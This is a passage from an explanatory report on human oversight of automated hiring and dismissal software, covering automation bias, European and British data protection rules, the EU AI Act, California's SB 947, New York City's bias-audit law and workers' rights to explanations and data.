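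Small tests are unreliable. A reviewer who catches 40% of wrong recommendations on average will usually catch between 4 and 12 in a test of 20, and between 30 and 50 in a test of 100. To get 100 cases, an employer would have to test each reviewer over many months or measure its reviewers as a group. The reviewer also can't phone the supervisor in an old case, so the test should give him credit for asking for the missing evidence. Feedback on the results might help him improve, but he would probably need a lot of it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had feedback on 12 applications, and those with the nearly perfect AI still overruled it afterwards in about one case in seven.

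The regional reviewer needs enough time to make an inquiry whenever a case calls for one. If 10 of his 30 cases do, he needs four hours at the rates above, twice what he has. The extra ten seconds in Dell'Acqua's experiment suggest that more time won't help if he spends it looking at the same graph.

Disagreeing with the machine should be no harder for a reviewer than agreeing with it. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Written reasons let others check an override later, but requiring them only for overrides makes it easier to agree. The employer could ask for a short reason in both cases, and judge reviewers by their results on test cases rather than by how many files they close.

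Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring example in which several people divide these tasks. Applicants record video answers, which software transcribes and scores from 0 to 100% for fit with the job. Poor sound causes transcript errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

A hiring manager looks at individual applicants. A warning tool alerts her to bad audio or a high rate of transcription errors, and she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician watches results across groups of applicants and can switch the scoring off. A compliance officer, who can also switch off the scoring, decides whether the problems the others report amount to unfair treatment.

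This arrangement deals with two of the problems in the experiments. The warning gives the hiring manager a specific reason to doubt a score, and she can watch the video to check it, so she doesn't have to guess when the software is wrong. The technician can spot a bias against one group that someone reviewing one applicant at a time couldn't see.

It also has weaknesses, some of which Gaube and colleagues point out. With many applicants and little time, the hiring manager may miss errors. She must both fill the job quickly and check the software, and these duties can conflict. When several people share the oversight, each may assume that another will act. The warning tool also covers only a known fault, so an applicant with perfect audio and an unusual career triggers no alert. A manager who has come to rely on alerts may then not check the software's recommendation, which would be an omission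 error.

The example is a design exercise, so nobody knows how many wrongly scored applicants it would rescue. An employer that adopted it could test this by planting recordings of good applicants, some with poor sound and others with clear sound but unusual careers. If managers rescued the first group but missed the second, the employer would know that the warnings worked but the human review didn't. It would then have to give managers more time with unusual applicants or stop letting the score decide who gets an interview.

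## What the law counts as a human decision

The reviewer in the regional office had time to look into only three of the 30 dismissals recommended to him and had to confirm the other 27. If the law treats those 27 as his decisions, the company escapes most rules on automated decisions. If it treats them as the software's, the company may have to justify letting software dismiss anyone. Legislators and courts have differed on when a decision counts as human and on what legal consequences follow.

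### Europe's rule and the guidance on it

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal clearly has such an effect, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a covered decision.

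Article 22 does not cover decisions with enough human involvement. It also lets employers fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer. An employer that does rely on consent, or on the contract, must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

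Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in February 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result. For a decision to count as human, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

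The regional reviewer has the authority and perhaps the competence. But in the 27 cases he didn't investigate, he never checked the workers' accounts or saw the roster, so under the guidelines those dismissals look solely automated. The three he investigated look like his own decisions. An employer therefore can't establish whether a human made a decision by describing its procedure in general terms, because the same procedure can produce both kinds of decision in one afternoon.

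The guidelines don't bind courts, and they set no minimum time per case. They also give employers fairly wide latitude in hiring. In one example, a company that receives tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out irrelevant ones because it has no other practical way to find suitable candidates. A rejected applicant could then contest the result, but not the use of software to reach it.

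The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. Under its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, the authorities work on the topic in their own countries, and the Board then combines their results. Investigators could ask employers for logs of how long reviewers spent on each applicant and how often they changed an outcome, which rejected applicants can hardly find out for themselves.

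### A score that is already a decision

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Each can then deny making an automated decision, the first because it only supplied a number, and the second because an employee signed the decision letter. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it kept the weights secret and maintained that its clients made the decisions. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, and when it took no action against SCHUFA, she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether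 the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the loan applicant could not have used the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

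The same reasoning should apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, although the case concerned credit. The court did not say how often an employer must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, and an overall rate of agreement could mislead. Suppose software recommends 100 applicants and turns down another 100, and a recruiter interviews half of the first group and nobody from the second. She has agreed with the software in 150 of 200 cases, or 75%, which might suggest some independence. But she rejected everyone the software turned down, so the score was the decision for those 100 people, however carefully she chose among the rest.

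### What Uber's reviewers had not done

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers, most of whom worked in Britain.

In one of the cases, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It argued that software only flagged suspicious activity, and that employees in its risk team in Kraków then investigated and made the decision. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

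The court put the burden of proof on Uber, which, unlike a driver in London, can know what an employee in Kraków read before confirming a deactivation. The ruling also gave legal weight to a tacit norm by treating the missing conversation as evidence that no one had really decided. It doesn't mean a company must always hold a hearing to satisfy Article 22. An employer might persuade another court with training records and detailed case notes, but it would have to create them, and a reviewer with four minutes per case has little time to write notes.

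The other two cases concerned information, and they extended Article 22 beyond dismissal. The court held that Uber made automated decisions when it allocated trips and set fares, and that Ola did so when it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". Each decision may be small, but together they determine much of what a driver earns. The EU's Platform Work Directive has since gone further for the most serious decisions, requiring a human to decide whether to close a platform worker's account.

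### Britain's revised rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The government can also set out in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

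The British test resembles the EU guidelines, but failing it has milder consequences. An employer no longer needs a contract, a specific law or consent to justify automating a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or union membership. The employer has to tell the worker about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

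A British employer can therefore admit that software made the 27 decisions and still comply with data protection law. This weakens the incentive Green warned about, to hire someone to click "confirm". A worker who knows that software dismissed her also at least knows what to challenge. But data protection law may entitle her to human review only after she has lost her job. For a hearing beforehand, she has to rely on ordinary dismissal law and the Acas code.

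### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. It classes as high-risk many systems that employers use to filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor workers, allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour, or help decide promotions and dismissals.

Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before using the system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell applicants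 and workers when a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

These duties address some of the regional reviewer's problems. He would have to get training, and he could argue that "support" includes enough time to make inquiries. But the Act sets no minimum time and doesn't require him to talk to the worker. The duty about automation bias may achieve little, since even training doesn't remove the bias.

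Employers also have longer to prepare than the Act originally allowed. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and other stand-alone high-risk systems. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

Some workers will wait longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. A vendor could release a screening program in November 2027 and sell the same version to new employers for years without meeting the requirements. Vendors update software often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption, but people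 are likely to dispute which updates are significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. When an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms someone, the article entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (*EU AI Act*). The reference page *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter, none of which contains Article 86, so read literally, the article already applies. But the provisions that class employment systems as high-risk are in one of those sections, so an employer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, and that the exemption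 for older systems will protect it after that.

### California's corroboration rule

California set its own test in Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers public and private employers of any size. An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

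| Reliance on the software | Rule for the employer |
|---|---|
| Sole | Prohibited |
| Primary | A person must corroborate the decision; the employee gets a written notice and, on request, a description of her data |
| Less than primary | None of these duties |

However much they rely on such software, employers may not use it to break employment law, infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability, or predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

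The ban on sole reliance covers cases like one described in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. A system terminated a software developer because of an error in its data and locked him out of his office and workstation, with no human involvement. He got his job back but lost three weeks' pay. Perhaps few employers go that far. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, cited a 2025 survey by a commercial CV-writing site. In that survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those (about 12% of all managers surveyed) let it make final decisions without human input.

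Most of the Act's effect therefore depends on what it requires when an employer relies primarily on software. A person must then corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the software's output or other relevant information. The Act's examples of other information include managers' evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers before the Act was signed, states that a manager will need to review these sources. Doing so would be prudent, but the Act provides only that supporting information "may include" them.

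The warehouse worker's pick counts produced the recommendation to dismiss her. Because of the word "or", the reviewer may corroborate that recommendation with the same pick counts, which are bound to support it. A court might hold that corroboration requires independent support, but the employer could answer that the Act expressly allows the original data.

Another provision helps her more, because it bars the employer from using the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A pick rate that ignores time spent training newcomers is accurate but incomplete and misleading. If the reviewer learned of the training and drew that conclusion, the company would have to set the recommendation aside. However, he has no duty to ask her, and the Act doesn't require him to have any particular competence or enough time.

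California's privacy regulations, which SB 947 leaves in place, set stricter requirements for the human reviewer. They cover larger businesses, which must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer could therefore meet SB 947's test by comparing a recommendation with its own data and still fail the regulations' test.

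An employer that relied primarily on software for a decision must give the employee a separate notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the software, that a person corroborated the output, whom she can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate. She can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. But the employer doesn't have to hear her side before it decides or reconsider the decision afterwards.

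### Who can enforce it

The dismissed worker can't sue under SB 947 herself. The Labor Commissioner, a state official, may investigate, issue citations, order temporary relief and go to court, and public prosecutors may also sue. (The Act doesn't mention California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for some labour law penalties on the state's behalf, so lawyers may dispute whether it applies.)

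The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If skipping corroboration counts as one violation and the state detects one case in ten, an employer would pay an average of $50 per uncorroborated dismissal. That is far less than the hearing in the earlier example, which cost £400 in a manager's time. The penalty alone would deter few employers, but the state can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal costs in court. CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement as another possible remedy.

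The Act doesn't apply to employees whose collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A union could use the waiver to bargain for stronger protection, such as a hearing before dismissal. The Act also exempts some aircraft and defence work, where federal law or a federal contract requires the software or makes it reasonably necessary.

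### From the 2025 veto to the 2026 law

California's legislature had passed a broader bill a year earlier. Senate Bill 7 covered independent contractors as well as employees, and required employers to give written notice before using software for employment decisions, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. It also banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline, terminate or deactivate workers. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a right to appeal and workers' right to sue, according to CSDA (2025), the association of California's special districts.

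Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, published in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he shared the concern about automated dismissals but called the notice rules "unfocused" because they would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input, since ratings can help an employer reward good workers, and he wanted to see how well the forthcoming privacy regulations worked before adding a new law.

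Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, dropped the requirement for notice before use and tried again in February 2026. The first version of SB 947 would have required "independent verification" and banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict their behaviour, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. By June the bill also contained limits on personalised pay and customer ratings, but much of this was removed over the summer.

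| | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the software's own data |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Individual data in setting pay | Only if it related directly to the job, or the tasks differed in cost | No specific limit |
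| Worker's access to data | A copy of up to 12 months' data | A description |
| Worker's right to sue | Yes | No |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |

The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators first removed the right to sue and later narrowed "worker" to "employee". The second change excludes app-based drivers who are independent contractors, the group at the centre of the European cases. One enforcement clause still refers to "deactivation", a remnant of the wider bill.

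These changes left customer ratings treated oddly in the final version. SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying mainly on ratings. SB 947 lets software flag an employee for poor ratings, and lists online customer reviews among the material a person may use to corroborate the flag. If the same unhappy customers gave the ratings and wrote the reviews, the person checking the flag would be counting their complaints twice.

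Business groups still opposed the bill. In June the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". They also thought the bill went beyond unfair automated dismissals and would discourage tools that can reduce bias. The objection about litigation rested mainly on the right to sue, which legislators removed. The hiring studies give some support to the objection about bias, because software sometimes treated groups more equally than recruiters did, but the enacted law doesn't cover hiring. When Newsom signed it, the Chamber objected to compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

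The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory, describing SB 947 as a ban on using AI to discipline or fire workers "without human oversight and corroborating data". That description is accurate unless "corroborating data" is read to mean new data. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, also acknowledged that "there is clearly still work to be done".

### When reliance becomes assistance

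An employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by maintaining that its software only assisted a manager. Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* that the bill would require human verification when employers use software "to assist" in these decisions. The enacted duty applies only when the employer "primarily relies" on the output, and the Act doesn't define "primarily". A company could claim the duty doesn't apply after only renaming the recommendation "information for managers", even if the 97% confidence figure stayed on the reviewer's screen.

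The Act contains a safeguard against this. Once the state shows that an employer used such software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This is the strongest part of the law for workers whose employers have good lawyers, and it resembles the Amsterdam court's approach to Uber.

Getting that far is difficult because an employer that considers its software mere assistance won't send a notice, so the worker may never learn that software was involved. Without a complaint, the Labor Commissioner has little reason to look at her case. The employer's description of its process therefore largely determines whether anyone checks that description. SB 7 would have helped by requiring notice before use, so workers would have known about the software before any dispute. Newsom may have been right that the duty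 was too broad, but limiting the notice to software used in discipline and dismissal would have met much of his objection.

Investigators with access to the records could test an employer's claim that its managers decide for themselves. Suppose the software recommends dismissal for anyone below 80% of target, and managers review files on both sides of that line. They dismiss 95 of 100 workers who reached 79%, but only five of 100 who reached 81%. Managers who weighed each case for themselves would hardly treat two such similar groups so differently, so the recommendation must largely determine who is dismissed. If managers see only the files the software has flagged, investigators can't make this comparison, but the employer has to explain how the managers could have exercised much independent judgment about whom to dismiss.

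The European tests are harder to avoid by relabelling, because they depend on the person's actual influence on the decision. But they have a similar weakness, since most dismissed workers and rejected applicants can't see how much influence the person had. Uber's drivers needed an organisation's support and an appeal to get a court to examine it.

### Protected from software but not from managers

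SB 947 also creates an anomaly for at-will employees, whom an employer can dismiss without giving any reason. The warehouse manager can dismiss a worker because he dislikes her football team, and he owes her no corroboration, notice or description of data. If software recommends dismissing her for three weeks of low output, and the company primarily relies on that recommendation, it owes her all three. An employer might reasonably object that the law imposes more duties when the dismissal has a better reason.

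One answer is that a faulty dismissal rule can affect workers in every warehouse a company runs before anyone notices, while a prejudiced manager can harm the people on his own team. Checking individual recommendations might reveal the fault. The scale of the possible harm is a good reason to regulate software, but it supports testing the whole system at least as much as corroborating each dismissal.

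Another answer starts from an informal protection that at-will workers had in practice. Many managers asked them "what happened?" although the law didn't require it. Workers lose this protection when an employer moves the decision to software, and they have no legal one to fall back on. SB 947 could partly replace it, but a replacement should at least include asking the worker what happened, and the Act leaves this out.

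The anomaly also limits what the law can do for her. If the reviewer finds her pick rate misleading, the company may not use the software's output to dismiss her, but the Act doesn't oblige it to keep her. A manager could still dismiss an at-will employee without giving a reason, as long as he didn't rely on the output and had no unlawful motive. Proving that he had secretly relied on it would be hard. In Britain or the Netherlands, many employees can challenge the reason for their dismissal whether a person or software proposed it, so rules on automated decisions add to a protection they already have.

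Extending the same protection to decisions by managers would remove the anomaly. The ILO convention's right to a defence before dismissal does not distinguish between decisions made by managers and those made by software. Under such a rule, an employer would gain nothing by calling its software an assistant, because the worker would have a right to a hearing either way. California's legislators chose a narrower rule, which still took them two attempts.

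## Notice, explanations and access to the data

A hearing helps a worker only if she knows what to dispute. If the company had told the warehouse worker only that she "no longer met requirements", she might have spent the meeting defending her punctuality and never mentioned the two newcomers.

Employers and legislators use "transparency" to mean at least four things. An employer can give people notice that it uses an automated decision system, describe how the system works, give its reasons for a particular decision, or hand over the data behind that decision. The table shows what the warehouse worker could learn from each after her dismissal.

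| What the employer provides | What she learns | Mistakes she could find |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Software played a part | None |
| Description of the system | It compares picks per hour with a target and uses nothing else | A missing fact, such as her training duties |
| Reasons for the decision | She was a fifth below target for three weeks | A reason she knows to be false |
| Access to the data | Her picks and hours for every shift | A wrong entry, such as picks credited to a colleague |

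Access to the data is the most reliable way to find a wrong entry. If the system had credited some of the warehouse worker's picks to a colleague whose scanner she borrowed, the stated reason would still have sounded right, and only the shift-by-shift record would have shown the mistake. But all her numbers were correct, so she could have studied them without finding anything wrong. She could have learned from a description of the system that it didn't count training.

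Notice is still useful, because people don't ask for data about a system they have never heard of. It also costs little to provide, which may be why legislators like it. California's SB 947 requires a notice after some dismissals. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut employers carrying out mass layoffs have had to disclose in writing whether AI contributed to them. A worker who reads such a disclosure has a reason to ask questions, but can't tell from it whether the employer made a mistake about her.

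### The smallest change that would have altered the result

To produce a counterfactual explanation of a rejection, a program starts from a person's data, *x*, and searches for the most similar data, *x′*, that the system *f* would have accepted:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = accept

Here *d* measures how much the two sets of data differ. Suppose an employer scores applicants for a bookkeeping job by this formula and interviews everyone who reaches 58:

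4 × years of experience + 0.5 × test mark − months since last job

Priya has five years' experience and a test mark of 80 out of 100, and according to the employer's records she left her last job 12 months ago. Her score is 20 + 40 − 12 = 48, so the employer rejects her. To pass by changing only one of these facts, she would need two and a half more years of experience, a perfect test mark, or a gap of two months instead of 12.

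Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the program compares a year with a mark or a month. It might divide each change by how much applicants typically differ. If they typically differ by four years, ten marks and eight months, the changes come to about 0.6, 2 and 1.3, and Priya will learn that she needed more experience. This is true but doesn't help her, because the employer will have filled the job long before she has the experience. She can't shorten a gap in the past either. If the employer limits the search to things she can change soon, the explanation will be that she needed a perfect mark.

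Suppose the software misread her CV, and she left her last job only two months ago. Her correct score is 58, so she should have had an interview. She would have noticed the mistake if the explanation had mentioned the gap, but not if it had mentioned only her experience or the test, although both of those explanations accurately describe how the system works. The employer chooses which explanation she sees. It could send her all three, but a system with 50 inputs may have hundreds of possible explanations.

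None of the three shows her whether the rule is a good one. Under this formula, a year out of work cancels three years of experience. Bookkeepers may lose their skills that fast, or the employer may have copied recruiters who distrusted career breaks. The advice may also go out of date. If the employer interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants instead of everyone above a fixed score, the score Priya needs next time will depend on who else applies.

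### Changing only what should not matter

An employer can also use the same technique to check its own decisions. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes changing only an applicant's protected characteristics, such as sex, race or being over 40, together with any data that stand in for them. The audit replaces these with the values of the more successful group, leaves the qualifications alone and scores the applicant again. The difference between the two scores is:

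Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x₀*)

If a woman scores 55 and would have scored 61 with a man's data, the difference, Δ, is −6. With a pass mark of 60, the audit flags her rejection because she would have passed with a man's data. It wouldn't flag the same difference for a woman who scored 30, since she would have failed either way.

Ordinary bias audits compare the selection rates of whole groups, so they can't show a reviewer which rejections to reconsider. Barach tried the method on American census records, treating an income above $50,000 as passing the screening. Reviewing 5% of the decisions, chosen by the size of the difference, covered 55% of the people harmed. Choosing the decisions by group membership covered only 6%.

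Barach counts a decision as biased if the test reverses it, so these figures show only that the method finds bias by that definition. They do not show that it finds what a court would call discrimination. The other dataset concerned reoffending, and neither included job applicants. The audit also misses any stand-in for a protected characteristic that nobody listed. It would treat Priya's gap as a possible sign of bias only if the auditor had listed career breaks as a stand-in for sex. It would not flag the warehouse worker's dismissal, which involved no protected characteristic.

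### Europe's right to an explanation

The leading European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her a score and explained that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, but the agency refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets.

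A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to check the assessment. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. CK would also need a list of the scores that the same formula had produced over a year, to test whether this information was accurate.

The Court of Justice held, more narrowly, that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

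An employer might therefore meet this duty with an explanation that did not reveal Priya's misread date. But the judges pointed out that people have a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. Priya should use both rights, because she would find the wrong date in her data and learn from the explanation that the date mattered.

The right to an explanation under the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so an employer with a genuine human reviewer may not owe one. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover some of those cases. The right to see one's data also covers decisions that a human reviews. Both rights can be slow to enforce. CK won a final decision in October 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough, but the city authorities refused to enforce it, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after that decision.

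### What applicants can see in the United States

California's privacy regulations come closest to the European rules. From 1 January 2027, the larger businesses they cover must tell applicants and workers before using an automated system to make a significant decision about them, such as one on hiring, pay or dismissal. On request, they must also explain the system's purpose and logic and how they used its output in that person's case, though they may withhold trade secrets. Applicants and workers can opt out unless the employer lets them appeal to a person. For hiring, pay and the allocation of work, the employer can also avoid the opt-out by ensuring that the system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

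These duties apply only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. If a human reviewer is involved enough to meet the regulations' standard, the employer doesn't owe the worker an explanation under these rules. Workers can therefore learn less about the software when human review is better, although they can still ask for their data under California's general privacy law.

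A lawsuit against Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, could give applicants another way to see their scores. According to Mills, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether scoring applicants triggers duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law. Under the Act, an employer that intends to reject someone because of a background report must first give her a copy, and the company that compiled the report must investigate any item she disputes. If the law covers applicant scores, Priya would have a chance to correct the date before the employer rejected her.

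She might find it harder to dispute a low score than a date, which is either right or wrong. The score is a prediction of how well she suits a job, and the company could answer that it had calculated the prediction correctly. The case was still undecided when Mills described it in October 2026.

### New York's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares the selection rates of groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish poor results and keep using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

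*Null Compliance* (2024) found 18 published audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The other employers did not necessarily break New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and outsiders can't tell an employer that the law doesn't cover from one that ignores it.

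For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for the reports. By early November 2024 they had found 44, which contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's, the level regulators treat as a warning.

The real disparities could be larger or smaller, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio is about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range wherever they could and found that 70% of the ratios might be below four-fifths.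 They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits contained hardly any information about the tool. One auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for imaginary applicants. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

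The city did little to find these problems. DLA Piper describes an audit of the department that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for a firm that performs these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

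The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. It may since have changed its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally.

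Even perfect compliance would not have helped Priya much. An audit might have shown her that a tool selected few women, but its averages would not have revealed a misread date.

### A score nobody could check

Access to her own data would have shown Priya the mistake because the formula was simple. Teachers in Houston could not check their scores. Their school district rated them partly on how much their pupils' test results had improved, using a statistical model run by the software company SAS, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the details secret, and the district didn't verify the calculations. Even a teacher with a complete list of her own pupils' results couldn't have worked out her score, because it also depended on the results of other teachers' pupils.

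In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the government. They had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. Private employees can't bring this claim, because the guarantee binds only public employers.

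Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, tried to measure how much such access matters. The study coded 168 legal disputes about algorithms by whether the people affected got evidence about the system and whether they succeeded. Success included a court judgment, a settlement of at least $50,000 or a regulator's finding against the organisation. Stewart lists 39 of the disputes under employment, and counting the entries gives these totals:

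| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 |

(Stewart's own summary puts the number without access at ten instead of 12.)

Despite the strong contrast, access may not have caused the successes. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. The table would look the same if access had no effect and judges granted it only to people who were going to win anyway. Stewart acknowledges this and describes the results as diagnostic, not causal.

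The coding has further problems. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim remained general. Specific claims probably succeed more often regardless of access. In at least four of the 21 successes, the claimants seem to have won access itself, so the same event counts as both cause and result. The successes also include Amazon's internal review of its CV screener and the Comptroller's audit in New York, which found that the city wasn't enforcing its law effectively. Three of the six failures involved contracts that sent disputes to private arbitration, which would have kept those workers out of court whatever evidence they had.

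The study is more useful for showing where claims fail than for predicting what a new right would achieve. Across all fields, the organisation gave a detailed explanation but no access to evidence in four disputes, and all four failed. Four is a small number, but the result is consistent with what happened to CK, who received an explanation but could not check whether it was true.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system after an adverse decision by submitting altered versions of their data and seeing how the score changes. In an invented example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, this test lets Maria choose which fact to change.

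Priya could use such a test to find out how much the gap had counted against her, and the warehouse worker could check whether a note about the training would have changed the recommendation.

A change in the score doesn't prove that the employer did anything wrong. Maria's score also rises to 0.69 when she replaces two older technologies on her CV with newer ones, and the employer could fairly say that these are different skills. Stewart accepts that somebody would still have to judge which changes shouldn't affect the score.

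### Trade secrets and gaming

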